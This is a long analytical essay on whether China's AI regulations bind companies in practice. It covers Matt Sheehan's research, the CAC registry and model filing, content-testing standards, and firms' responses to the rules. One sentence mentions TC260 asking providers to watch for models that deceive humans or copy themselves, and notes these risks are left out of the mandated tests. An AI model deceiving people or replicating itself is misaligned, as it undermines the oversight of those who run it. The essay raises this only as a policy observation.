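# Matt Sheehan and the Carnegie Endowment on Whether China's AI Regulations Bind Firms in Practice

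## What does Sheehan claim about China's AI rules, and whom is he answering?

Since 2021 the Chinese government has issued more than half a dozen binding national regulations on algorithms and artificial intelligence. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which controls online content, drafted most of them. They cover the algorithms that rank news and video feeds, AI-generated images and sound, and chatbots like ChatGPT. Matt Sheehan, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, has written about these rules since the first appeared and argues that they make real demands on companies. Carnegie takes no institutional position on policy, so the view is his and, in places, his co-authors'.

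Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, described two mistakes that many foreign commentators make. Some dismiss the rules as meaningless because they think Xi Jinping and the Chinese Communist Party have unchecked power to disregard them. Others use the rules as a political prop without examining them. Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, called China's efforts a "wake up call to the nation" when he announced plans in 2023 to regulate AI, and he warned against letting a rival "write the rules of the road".

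Sheehan concedes that both attitudes have some basis in reality, but he objects that the people who hold them skip the text of the rules. The specific requirements matter because engineers have to build products around them. Chinese companies then take those products abroad, so a content rule from Beijing could shape a language model in Indonesia. The requirements also rely on tools, such as disclosure forms, model audits and technical standards, that a democracy could use for quite different ends. A government can study how those tools work without sharing the party's aim of controlling information, which Sheehan ranks first among its motives.

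He also thinks Schumer misreads Beijing's motives. Sheehan calls global leadership in AI rules a "nice-to-have" for Chinese officials. If they had wanted to write rules for the world, he argues, recommendation algorithms would have been an odd place to start. These algorithms hardly figured in the international debate, and the Chinese regulation on them never uses the term "artificial intelligence".

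In July 2023, Sheehan put much of this in the future tense, writing that the rules "will reshape" how companies build AI. The oldest of the three main regulations had been in force for sixteen months, and he had more to say about how officials wrote the rules than about how firms responded.

Schumer had cited competition with China as a reason to regulate AI, but by 2026 President Trump was citing it as a reason not to. He called off the signing of an order on testing AI models because "we're leading China", then signed a slimmer version two weeks later. In *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, Sheehan (2026) replied that China had largely caught up with the United States during four years under the world's most burdensome AI regulations. He doesn't say that the regulations caused this, and gives more weight to capital, researchers and computing power. But this version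 of the argument depends much more on the rules binding companies in practice, because if Chinese companies had ignored them all along, their success would not show Americans whether regulation slows companies down.

### The regulator and the three founding rules

Sheehan came to the subject as a reporter. He lived in China from 2010 to 2016 and later led research on Chinese technology at MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank. He told the newsletter aiproem, in *Matt Sheehan on China's AI Policies*, that he turned to regulation in 2021, betting that if China stayed near the frontier of AI, its domestic rules would have effects well beyond its borders.

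The CAC dates from 2014. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, cites the Chinese description of it as "one organization with two nameplates", meaning that it sits inside the party bureaucracy and also has an identity as a government agency. Its core job has always been online content, but it has expanded into cybersecurity and data policy. It has plenty of power but limited in-house AI expertise, so it consults widely, sometimes with more than a hundred outside experts on a single regulation, and asks some of them to draft passages.

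The CAC circulates a draft among its own bureaus, sends it to other ministries, releases it for public comment, and then returns it to the ministries. Some ministries sign the final version and add their own concerns. For example, a ban on using algorithms for unfair competition appeared only in the final text of the recommendation algorithm rules, after China's antitrust authority had joined as a signatory.

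| Regulation | Draft | Final text | In force | Signatories | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithm rules | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 | CAC, industry ministry, police ministry, market regulator | Intervene by hand in lists of trending topics; let users switch recommendations off and delete their personal tags; no unreasonable price discrimination; protect the pay and rest of workers whom an algorithm schedules |
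| Deep synthesis rules | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | CAC, industry ministry, police ministry | Put a digital watermark in all AI-generated or AI-altered content and a visible label where it might mislead; no "fake news"; review prompts and outputs; register users by real name |
| Generative AI measures | 11 April 2023 | July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | CAC, state planning commission, five other bodies | Register and test models before public release; keep outputs within China's content controls; meet the duties in the two earlier regulations |

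The generative AI measures apply to services offered to the public in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that the measures overlap heavily with the earlier regulations. The April 2023 draft was stricter than the final text and would have required providers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data.

All three regulations also require providers to file with the CAC's algorithm registry if their services have "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization". In the filing, providers describe their algorithms and training data and submit a security self-assessment.

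### What "symbolic" can mean

People who call these rules symbolic may be making any of several claims, and evidence against one of them can leave the others standing.

The CAC's rules are law. Sheehan (2022), in *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored*, compared the CAC's approach with that of the Ministry of Science and Technology, which had published ethical guidelines and relied on companies to supervise themselves. A firm can disregard those guidelines without breaking any regulation, but the CAC's rules legally require platforms to let users turn off recommendations.

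A reasonable test is that a rule binds in practice when a firm changes, delays or withholds a product because of it. Many laws fail this test. The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025), which Sheehan wrote with his colleague Scott Singer, says the first two regulations had "some practical impacts", such as the off switch that platforms added for recommendations. It also acknowledges that many provisions were too vague to enforce, such as the duty to "actively transmit positive energy", which is much harder than an off switch for engineers to build or inspectors to check.

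Enforcement can also vary from firm to firm and from year to year. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, a 2026 post in his newsletter, Sheehan traces the duty to label AI-generated content back to the autumn of 2021 and says that at first it "wasn't really enforced". Regulators then issued further rules and technical standards, but by his account they had firmly established the duty only in the autumn of 2025, so for about four years it was law but was not reliably enforced.

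The argument from Xi's unchecked power is mostly about whether the party is bound by its own rules. Sheehan's claim is about companies, and a party that can ignore its own rules can still make companies follow them.

A better objection is that companies fear the CAC regardless of what the rules require. In April 2018, almost four years before the recommendation algorithm rules took effect and when no other regulation on algorithms existed, the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao, a popular news app, for three weeks. The founder of its parent company, ByteDance, apologized in public and promised to bring the app's algorithms into line with national values. So a firm's obedience to the regulator doesn't by itself show that a written requirement had any effect. Stronger evidence would be a firm doing what a particular clause requires when general fear of the CAC would not have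 produced the same result. The off switch looks like such a case, since a frightened platform guessing at the party's wishes would more likely have censored harder than given its users a control.

### Tracing a rule backwards

Sheehan calls his method reverse engineering. He starts with the finished regulation, splits it into its terms, concepts and requirements, and follows each of these back to where it first turned up. He sorts what he finds into four layers, which he calls a policy funnel:

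- real-world events, such as a new technology or a scandal, which create a problem and limit the possible responses
- the ideology of Xi and the party, through which officials decide what counts as a problem
- the "world of ideas", in which scholars, journalists, think tanks and company lobbyists argue over solutions
- the party and state bureaucracies, where officials turn proposals into text

Ideas move back and forth between these layers. In Sheehan's model Xi sets the direction and has the last word, but for the AI rules Sheehan finds most of the activity in the public debate and the ministries. He sees little sign that Xi decided everything, as the dismissive view tends to assume. State media often describe Xi as directing policy in other fields but have not done so for these regulations, and the texts lack the uncompromising style of policies that Xi made his own, such as the Covid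 lockdowns.

Sheehan's evidence is mostly in Chinese. He counts how often a term appears in state newspapers as a rough proxy for the party's interest in it. He has also used the user manual for the algorithm registry and a slide deck, which an industry alliance put on its website in 2020, recapping a year of committee work for the CAC. He also talks to people who advised on the drafts. They told him, for example, that a magazine exposé about food-delivery riders had prompted the clauses on workers. Advisers have some reason to exaggerate the influence of advice, but in this case the dates of the article, the public outcry and the draft fit their story.

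Sheehan's best worked example is the change of term from "deepfakes" to "deep synthesis". In early 2019 Chinese internet users were arguing about deepfakes, after someone swapped one actress's face for another's in a clip from a 1994 television series. That August a face-swapping app, Zao, became the most-downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days. By December 2020 the party's Central Committee was calling for law on "deepfakes", using that word. But the regulation the CAC drafted in January 2022 covers "deep synthesis" and does not contain the word "deepfake".

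Sheehan traces the term "deep synthesis" to Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat. Tencent also owns streaming platforms, a film studio and online games, so it had a good deal to gain from AI-generated media. In May 2020 its research institute published a report that called the use of "deepfake" for all such content "amateur and unscientific" and proposed "deep synthesis" as a neutral alternative. The institute did not oppose all regulation, but it warned governments not to rush. The term had never appeared in Chinese state media before the report was published.

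Tencent's plan may have partly backfired. It had described many applications beyond face-swapping to show how useful the technology was, and the CAC adopted that broad definition along with the friendly name. The final rules cover AI-generated text and image enhancement, which are not usually called deepfakes. Their wording also covered chatbots when the CAC signed them, five days before the release of ChatGPT.

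Sheehan has good evidence for where the term came from but little for how it got into the draft, which he admits is "a mystery." Tencent's lobbyists may have pushed for it, or officials may have picked up a word that was already in use. He also acknowledges that the CAC may have planned a broad rule anyway.

The episode hints that companies expected the rules to matter, since Tencent had little reason to work on softening the language of a regulation it planned to ignore. But Tencent published the report two and a half years before the CAC signed the rules, so the episode is evidence of what the company feared and doesn't show what it did afterwards.

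By working backwards from a text, Sheehan can find out who wanted a clause, who renamed it and who watered it down. He can't learn whether anyone obeys it without looking at what happened after it took effect. He acknowledges this limit in the case of delivery riders, putting the effect of the rules on their working lives "beyond the scope" of his paper.

He also offered the method as a way to predict policy, but its record there is mixed. In July 2023, shortly after China's State Council announced preparations for a comprehensive AI law, Sheehan wrote that a draft might appear in late 2023 or 2024. He had read the official signals correctly, but the government later postponed the plan and kept adding narrower rules instead.

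### The works behind the argument, and one that is missing

Sheehan has made the case in pieces, and his confidence has grown along the way:

- In the January 2022 commentary, Sheehan answered readers who saw the new rules as a "fig leaf" for human rights abuses. He called the CAC's moves the strongest in the field, but hedged his claims about their effects with phrases like "if put into practice".
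- A short piece of December 2022 looked at the algorithm registry.
- The July 2023 paper set out the two traps, the three regulations and the policy funnel.
- The February 2024 paper traced the first two regulations to their origins.
- Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, moved on to the risks of advanced AI, which he found rising on Beijing's list of priorities.
- The July 2025 paper with Singer contains the plainest concession, on unenforceable provisions.
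- The June 2026 article has the strongest wording. There the regulations "impose real demands on companies", including extensive vetting of models and training data before release.

In July, Sheehan (2026) added in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that the United States should not copy China's approach, much of which conflicts with American values on free speech, but could learn from its regulatory mechanisms.

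The list lacks a paper that Sheehan planned. He intended the 2023 paper as the first of three, and in the second he announced that the third would examine the debates behind the generative AI measures. As of December 2026, the third has not come out. The Carnegie Endowment's *China AI Initiative* page, which presents the project that Sheehan co-directs, still features the second paper, and Sheehan's own website lists no third. He now calls the generative AI regulation "by far the most impactful" of China's moves on AI, but his 2025 paper with Singer covers the debate behind it in only a few paragraphs, on the scholars who published objections to the April 2023 draft and the companies, above all Baidu, that lobbied quietly against it.

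## Does the algorithm registry work as a record or as a licence?

A company needs a licence before it acts, but it can often file a record afterwards. The Chinese government has long used both to regulate the internet. Commercial websites need a licence, while Sheehan notes that noncommercial ones only have to register. If the algorithm registry is only a record, the CAC can use it to learn about products but not to delay them, and the registry would be weak evidence that the rules bind companies in practice.

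The legal text describes a record. Under Article 24 of the recommendation algorithm rules, a provider has ten working days after launching a service to file its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the information it proposes to make public. Article 27 also requires the provider to carry out a security assessment.

The registry's likely inspirations also concerned disclosure more than permission. The earliest public call Sheehan found for a registry came in 2016, after a student died following bogus medical treatment advertised on Baidu. Liu Deliang, a legal academic, argued that without a registry nobody outside Baidu could tell whether it had tampered with search results for money. Later, when the CAC was consulting on the recommendation algorithm rules, one expert pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms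 its own agencies use.

Read literally, the public opinion threshold for filing covers services that can shape public opinion or get people to act together. The CAC had already used the same wording in a 2018 document on security assessments, but many companies were unsure whether they fell under it. In practice it applied broadly. The first filings included an app that recommends parenting tips, and the food-delivery platforms filed the algorithms that dispatch their riders. Companies file individual algorithms rather than whole apps, and one app has needed more than five filings.

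### What a filing contains

The CAC published the first thirty filings in August 2022, most of them a single page long. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found almost no meaningful detail in them. For example, the social media platform Weibo described its list of trending searches in terms an outsider could have guessed, as the sum of popularity in searches, discussion and sharing, multiplied by an "interaction rate coefficient".

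Sheehan and Du then examined a user manual that the CAC had posted on the registry's website. The manual contains screenshots of the filing forms. On one form, the company must name every dataset it used to train the algorithm, whether open-source or self-built, and give its source. It must also state whether the inputs include biometric or other personal information. On another form, it uploads its security self-assessment as a PDF. The CAC keeps these answers private because of concerns over trade secrets.

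The manual gives the titles of further sections, such as "Algorithm Risk and Prevention Mechanism", but not their contents, and Sheehan and Du couldn't tell whether the self-assessments were cursory or thorough. They found no sign that companies had to give the government direct access to their algorithms or code, which some observers had believed was required.

Officials probably could not have made much use of the code. The Wall Street Journal described a meeting at which ByteDance's representatives had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the CAC. But in an article published nine days after ChatGPT's release, Sheehan and Du argued that the registry could grow into something stronger, because the filings would show officials the gaps in their knowledge and give them a basis for demanding more. They compared it with China's early internet controls, which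 many people called futile but the government gradually tightened.

### How filing became testing

The demands on companies grew in 2023, but little of the change appeared in the law. Article 17 of the generative AI measures repeats the earlier duties to file and to carry out a security assessment. In practice, Sheehan reports, officials began to treat registration "more like a licensing regime", withholding acceptance of filings until they were satisfied that a model was safe. They did this at first through informal exchanges with companies.

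Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. She wrote that, according to lawyers, many AI firms only had to register their security assessments with the CAC's local offices and did not need a licence before launching a public service. That fits her wider view that Beijing has been deliberately lenient with AI companies.

Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, compared the two claims in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* and tried to settle which was right. Bit Wise read the official documents and then, between April and June 2024, spoke to several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process.

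There are two procedures, the original algorithm registration and the large-model filing. The registration is largely a formality. A company with a public-facing generative AI product usually completes it first and then goes through the large-model filing, for which it has to give officials test accounts so that they can try the model before release. If they don't like how the model behaves, the company fine-tunes it and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds. The CAC doesn't use the term "large-model filing", and it hints that the procedure is separate only by announcing the accepted models outside the registry's website.

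So Zhang's description fits the original registration, which is all that many algorithms go through. For a public chatbot, Sheehan's is much more accurate, because the CAC can keep it offline until satisfied. The involvement of local offices is consistent with this, since companies give their test accounts to the provincial authorities. But Sheehan wrongly describes officials as making the existing registration stricter, when they had set up a second procedure alongside it.

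Bit Wise's article isn't a fully independent check on Sheehan, because he commented on a draft, but its main evidence is the lawyers' own experience. The lawyers agreed on the difference between the two procedures but contradicted each other on some of the details. Some thought that companies start the large-model filing themselves, and others that it always begins with a request from the CAC. It was also unclear whether provincial offices test the models or just forward the documents to Beijing. One company's experience might differ from another's, or from its own three months later. One lawyer said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

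The large-model filing binds companies in practice, because the repeated rounds of fine-tuning change a product before its release. But officials' demands went well beyond the wording of Article 17. This complicates Sheehan's case a little, because the filing is better evidence of the CAC's power over companies than of the force of the written rule.

Officials have since made the system more orderly. An application that calls an already filed model, for example through a programming interface, now only needs to be registered with a local office, which is close to what Zhang described. Filing has also spread to models that run on phones. In July 2026 the authorities announced that seven such services, including Apple Intelligence, had completed filing, according to Sina Tech's *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026).

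### One chatbot from training data to launch

Companies also have to meet numerical targets. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, first proposed them in October 2023 in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023). The final version, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), followed in February. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a full national standard, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is much more detailed than the 2023 draft, but the main pass marks are the same.

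A company that wants to offer the Chinese public a chatbot built on a model it trained itself must start by checking the training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website, it has to check a sample, and it can't use the source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It checks again after collecting the data and then filters all of it. Finally, people read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96 percent must be clean. The company also scans at least a tenth of the data automatically, and at least 98 percent of that sample must be clean.

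Sheehan described the 4 percent limit in the 2023 draft as applying to each dataset, but it applied to a sample of the training data as a whole. The limit for a single source was 5 percent.

Next the company tests the chatbot's answers. It needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, which range from inciting subversion and harming the national image to age discrimination, copyright infringement and unhelpful answers. It asks the chatbot at least 1,000 of these questions. If fewer than 90 percent of the answers are free of all 31 risks, the company has to retrain the chatbot and test it again.

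A chatbot could do well on that test by refusing to discuss anything delicate, so there are two more tests, with at least 300 questions each. One test has questions the chatbot should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 percent of them, or 285 out of 300. The other has questions it should answer, on subjects that include China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", and it may refuse no more than 15 out of 300.

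The company's submission includes its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and its rules for the workers who label its data. The keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries, and the standard calls for updates at least once a week. Officials log in through their test accounts only after the company has submitted these materials. They have not published what they ask, but the insiders who spoke to Bit Wise all expected content control to be the priority. The company and the CAC apparently stay in contact after the launch.

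The official round matters because the company writes its own test questions. The standard sets the number of questions and the risks they must cover, but a company could still choose easy ones. Baidu, DeepSeek and the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei were also among the organizations that drafted the standard. It is formally only recommended, as the "T" in its number, GB/T 45654, indicates. Its force comes mostly from its use in the filing process, which it is meant to support. Its English translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology think it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

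The tests also omit much of what people outside China usually mean by AI safety. In the 2024 document, TC260 asked providers to pay attention to models that might deceive humans, copy themselves or help create biological weapons. None of these is among the 31 risks in the current standard, so a company can meet the 90 percent mark without testing for any of them.

### Why the counts give no refusal rate

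The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) publishes running totals of the generative AI services that have completed the national filing. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) gives its figures for the first two years, and *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (MLex, 2026) covers the third. The 2026 figures are in *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) and the latest official notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (CAC, 2026). The last column of the table shows the applications that call a filed model and have registered locally.

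| Up to | Services filed nationally | Added since the row above | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | | |
| December 2024 | 302 | 238 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 446 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 48 | 481 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 449 | 955 |

In September and October 2026, 133 services completed the filing, more than twice as many as in all of 2023. The totals don't show whether more companies applied, officials worked faster or the tests became easier to pass.

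The published figures give no refusal rate because the CAC announces only successful applications. One of the lawyers who spoke to Bit Wise doubted that it is even possible to fail, because a company that doesn't pass adjusts its model and tries again. Some companies may repeat this for a long time, and those that give up don't appear in the figures. Analysts can still learn a lot about the industry from the registration records. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, for instance, uses a spreadsheet of thousands of them to examine which companies and regions build the most generative AI.

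Comparing the filings with the number of models in existence could overstate the failures, because models may be unregistered for other reasons. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36kr counted 305 models, of which only about 45 percent were registered, leaving nearly 170 unregistered. But academic research institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to put them online. Other developers may have built models for their own use or may still have been waiting for an answer.

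How long a filing takes would be more informative, but the figures are patchy. In February 2026 officials in Beijing announced that one-on-one guidance for companies had cut the average filing time there to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). By then 216 models had completed the filing in the city, more than a quarter of the national total. Two months is a long time for a formality, and the average had previously been longer. But a company can keep improving its product while it waits, so the filing doesn't necessarily delay every launch by two months.

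## What have firms changed, and what have regulators learned?

The large-model filing gives officials a direct way to change a product, but it covers only generative AI offered to the public. For other products, the evidence comes from interviews, companies' own filings and changes that any user can see.

### Riders, feeds and chatbots

In September 2020 the Chinese magazine Renwu published a long investigation called "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System". Sheehan recounts in his 2024 paper that about 6 million people were delivering meals in China by then, and that two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, controlled 98 percent of the market. Their algorithms assigned orders, planned routes, set deadlines and calculated pay. The companies were competing fiercely and often tuned the algorithms to minimize both delivery times and pay. Riders ran red lights and rode against traffic to keep up.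 The article spread quickly, and state media joined in the criticism.

The companies made their first changes before any rule required them. Ele.me let customers choose to wait five more minutes, and Meituan added eight minutes of "flexible delivery time". Many commentators dismissed both changes as cosmetic. In July 2021 seven agencies, including the CAC, issued guidance in which they told platforms to set deadlines with a "moderate algorithm" rather than "the strictest algorithm". The recommendation algorithm rules then created a binding duty to protect workers scheduled by an algorithm.

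Sheehan has two main pieces of evidence for what the companies did next. An engineering manager at one of the platforms told him in July 2022 that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top engineering priority. Meituan also states in its public registry filing that its algorithm makes four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest.

Neither piece of evidence is very strong. The first is one unnamed manager's account. The second is Meituan's description of itself, written for the regulator and the public, and it doesn't show how generous the four estimates are. If Meituan had shortened all four, using the longest might not help riders much. It's also hard to tell which pressure mattered most, because the public outcry, the guidance and the regulation all pushed in the same direction within about eighteen months.

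The evidence for the off switch on recommendation feeds is better, because anyone can open an app and look for it. In a December 2019 regulation, the CAC had told platforms to respect users' right to make selections but hadn't explained what that meant. The recommendation algorithm rules made this specific enough for engineers to build. 解, 任 and 周 (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, say in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* that the platform must put the option in the product's interface and explain the basic logic of its recommendations to users. The 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Sheehan and Singer credits the regulation with pushing platforms to add the switch. But this may have been a small concession, because a platform loses little if most people leave the recommendations on, and the existence of the switch doesn't show how many people use it.

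Sheehan wrote in June 2026 that the testing requirements for generative AI at first slowed the release of Chinese models. Some companies waited several months for approval. Others looked at the requirements and moved to industrial uses instead. He doesn't name the companies, say how many there were or explain how he knows.

The waiting is easy to believe, since the average filing in Beijing still took two months in 2026, after officials had sped it up. The move to industrial uses is harder to attribute to the rules. The generative AI measures only cover services offered to the public, which gave companies a reason to sell software to factories instead. But American export controls announced in October 2022 threatened the supply of chips that Chinese companies needed to train large models, and that could also have put some of them off chatbots. If Sheehan is right, the rules had a large effect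 here, since abandoning a product is a much bigger change than adding a switch, but this is also the effect with the least evidence that an outsider can check.

### How one rule prepares the next

Sheehan also argues that the rules have changed the regulator. A narrow rule creates a tool, such as the algorithm registry. Officials have to meet companies to use it, and in those meetings they learn how the technology works and what they can reasonably demand. They then build the next rule around the same tool, with better requirements.

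In his 2023 paper, Sheehan called the registry "regulatory scaffolding". He wasn't sure the information in the filings would be useful to officials, but he expected ministries could easily add the registry to later regulations. They did, and the deep synthesis rules also extended the filing requirement to companies that supply the technology to other providers.

The Wall Street Journal reported that in the early meeting where ByteDance's representatives resorted to metaphors, the CAC's officials "displayed little understanding of the technical details". Sheehan considered such meetings awkward but probably necessary, because officials would find out what they didn't know and could then train or hire people to fill the gaps. Two years later, he and Singer wrote that the first regulations had given the CAC hands-on experience of which information was useful and which interventions were feasible.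 By June 2026, Sheehan thought years of frequent meetings had given officials a much better grasp of the technology, which had made enforcement "far more streamlined and reasonable".

The CAC had begun studying AI before it had a registry. In early 2019 it asked an industry alliance to set up a committee on AI and online content, which held workshops on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes with academics and platform companies. Yet by Sheehan's account, officials still had only a crude understanding when they began meeting companies about their algorithms in 2022. The alliance ran the committee, so the CAC's own staff may not have learned much from it, which would fit Sheehan's view that direct contact with companies matters.

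The Chinese government's slogan for this way of regulating is *xiao, kuai, ling*, or "small, fast, flexible". "Small" means each regulation deals with one problem, unlike the European Union's AI Act, which tries to cover the whole field. "Fast" means officials issue a rule quickly and replace or extend it when it proves inadequate. "Flexible" means they leave many details to technical standards, which companies and researchers help to write.

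Overlapping regulations have confused companies. The deep synthesis rules took effect in January 2023, and by April the CAC had drafted another regulation covering almost exactly the same applications. Sheehan says that regulators accept this confusion in order to keep up with a fast-changing technology. New rules also add to companies' existing obligations. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) advises companies in that business that they must comply with both the new rules and all three founding regulations.

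### Labels for AI-generated content

Officials improved the labelling requirement over several attempts, though not very fast. In November 2019, after the outcry over the face-swapping app Zao, the CAC and two other bodies required conspicuous labels on "false audiovisual information" made with deep learning. The scope of the rule and the labels it required were unclear. The deep synthesis rules extended the duty to other kinds of AI-generated content, and a technical standard added detail in 2023. In March 2025, regulators adopted a separate regulation on labelling, which took effect on 1 September. It requires both a visible notice and a hidden tag in the file's metadata.

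The regulation took effect almost six years after the first attempt, which could reflect patient learning or a series of rules that didn't work.

But the timing of the technical standards did improve. After the generative AI measures came out in July 2023, companies had to wait until October for even a draft of the tests. The national standard for labelling took effect on the same day as the labelling regulation. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) reports that China's AI policy community celebrated this as a "pioneering breakthrough". The legal scholar Zhang Linghan wrote that China had moved from principles to "refined regulation", but her commentary had official approval, so she was not a neutral judge.

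The dates are public and don't depend on Sheehan's conversations, which makes them some of the best independent evidence that regulators have learned. They show that officials got better at coordinating a regulation with its standard, but not that officials understand AI models better.

### The rules on AI companions

The CAC's rules on human-like AI are a newer test. They cover AI services that imitate a human personality and offer the public sustained emotional interaction, such as virtual friends and partners. The CAC released a draft in the last days of 2025 and published the final text with four other government bodies on 10 April 2026. The rules took effect on 15 July.

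The final text, which the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa translated in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), relies heavily on older tools. Providers must label AI-generated content and file their algorithms under the recommendation algorithm rules, and officials check the filings every year. Providers must also carry out a security assessment and send the report to the provincial CAC office when they launch a service, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check the assessments and filings of the apps they carry. The text also includes a special mode for minors, which the government already required of mobile internet providers.

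Other duties are new for AI services:

- Providers must collect each user's age and the details of a guardian or emergency contact.
- They must remind people of the time after every two hours of continuous use.
- They must stop when a user asks to leave, and may not prolong the conversation to keep the user there.
- They may not flatter users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer.

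The rules also encourage, but don't require, companies to test products in a government-backed "sandbox". Singer and Sheehan note that the 2023 generative AI measures had contained a vague call to combat addiction, with no details or follow-up enforcement, so the CAC was using the new rules to fill a gap it had left.

The CAC changed the draft a good deal before finalizing it:

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
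|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Those that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with people | Only those with *sustained* emotional interaction; customer service, work assistants and education are exempt if they don't involve it |
| Training on users' chats | Each user must give separate consent | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| A user who clearly brings up self-harm | A human must take over the conversation | The provider must offer help and alert a guardian or emergency contact |
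| Minors | A guardian must approve the use of companion services | No virtual partners or relatives; a guardian must approve other human-like services for children under 14 |
| Elderly users | No imitation of the user's relatives | Guidance on healthy use and prominent risk warnings |

Most of these changes favour companies, although the rule for minors became stricter. The draft's clause on consent would have been especially burdensome. Under the existing standard, a company can train on users' chats by default if users can find the opt-out within four clicks. In February, Singer and Sheehan correctly identified the clause as one of the most likely to be softened.

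Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, expected companies to resist the same clause. In *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, he also predicted that the CAC would water down the demand for training data to reflect "core socialist values". The CAC gave way on a clause that mattered commercially, but the final text keeps the political requirement that training data conform to these values.

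Companies reacted before the rules took effect. In early July ByteDance told users of Doubao, the most popular chatbot in China, that it would close the chatbot's custom characters on 15 July. Alibaba announced that Qwen would disable its "humanlike interactive agents" on 10 July and its other agents five days later (Chen 2026, *Are we human?*, South China Morning Post). Tencent sent a similar notice for Yuanbao, according to local media.

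This is a visible change to popular products, timed to the start of a specific rule. There are some reasons to doubt that the rule caused it. Doubao's notice attributed the closure to "product function adjustments" and didn't mention the rules. In *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), a report for the state newspaper Global Times, an industry observer suggested that the companies also wanted to spend less on features with poor commercial prospects. And on 26 June, before the rules applied, Shanghai's internet regulator had announced the removal of more than 14,000 non-compliant AI agents, so companies already had reason to be nervous. But it is unlikely that competitors all lost interest in the same feature in the same fortnight by coincidence.

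But ByteDance stayed in the business. Its notice directed users to a separate companion app, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026). The rules therefore seem to have moved part of the service out of the main chatbot.

The companies also went further than they had to. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026) points out that their custom characters also helped people practise languages and write stories. The rules exempt educational services that don't involve sustained emotional interaction, so the companies could probably have kept some of the characters. Perhaps they found it easier to remove them all than to work out which ones counted as companions.

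### Are officials more competent, or just more lenient?

The later regulations reuse earlier tools, as Sheehan expected. It is harder to show that officials' understanding has grown. The main evidence is Sheehan's judgement, which draws heavily on his conversations with people in China's AI policy world.

Enforcement could have become more "reasonable" for political reasons. In their 2025 paper, Sheehan and Singer describe how Beijing loosened its controls after ChatGPT showed that Chinese companies had fallen behind, while the economy was weak. In 2026 they explained the trend towards simpler compliance as a way to avoid damaging China's competitiveness. They have also suggested that officials may now see chatbots as less of a threat than social media, because a forbidden answer reaches one person while a forbidden post can reach millions. If the leadership wanted more models approved, officials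 could approve them faster without knowing any more about AI than they did in 2022.

The 2025 paper treats the rise in approvals during 2024 as a sign that the authorities were confident they could control what chatbots say. But the number of approvals doesn't show how well officials judged the services.

The companion rules also fit the argument poorly. In 2023 the CAC drafted a requirement for accurate training data that companies could not meet, and it had to retreat. Two and a half years later it again published a draft with costly demands, then dropped them. If officials had learned what was feasible, one might have expected a more realistic first draft. Ding treats this kind of pushback as a routine part of compliance work at Chinese companies. The CAC may even publish strict drafts on purpose and let companies tell it which parts won't work. That would be sensible, but it would mean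 that companies still hold much of the expertise.

Some of it also belongs to outside advisers. While the CAC was revising the draft, Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who sits on the standards committee TC260, proposed a test for "emotional interaction". A conversation would count if it met two of three conditions: the AI actively recognizes the user's emotions, the results affect its answers, and it replies in a "structured empathetic style". The final regulation contains nothing so precise. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, an article in a Chinese university journal, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticize the regulation's definitions and say it is unclear exactly who has to comply.

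## How evenly are the rules enforced, and whom do they leave unbound?

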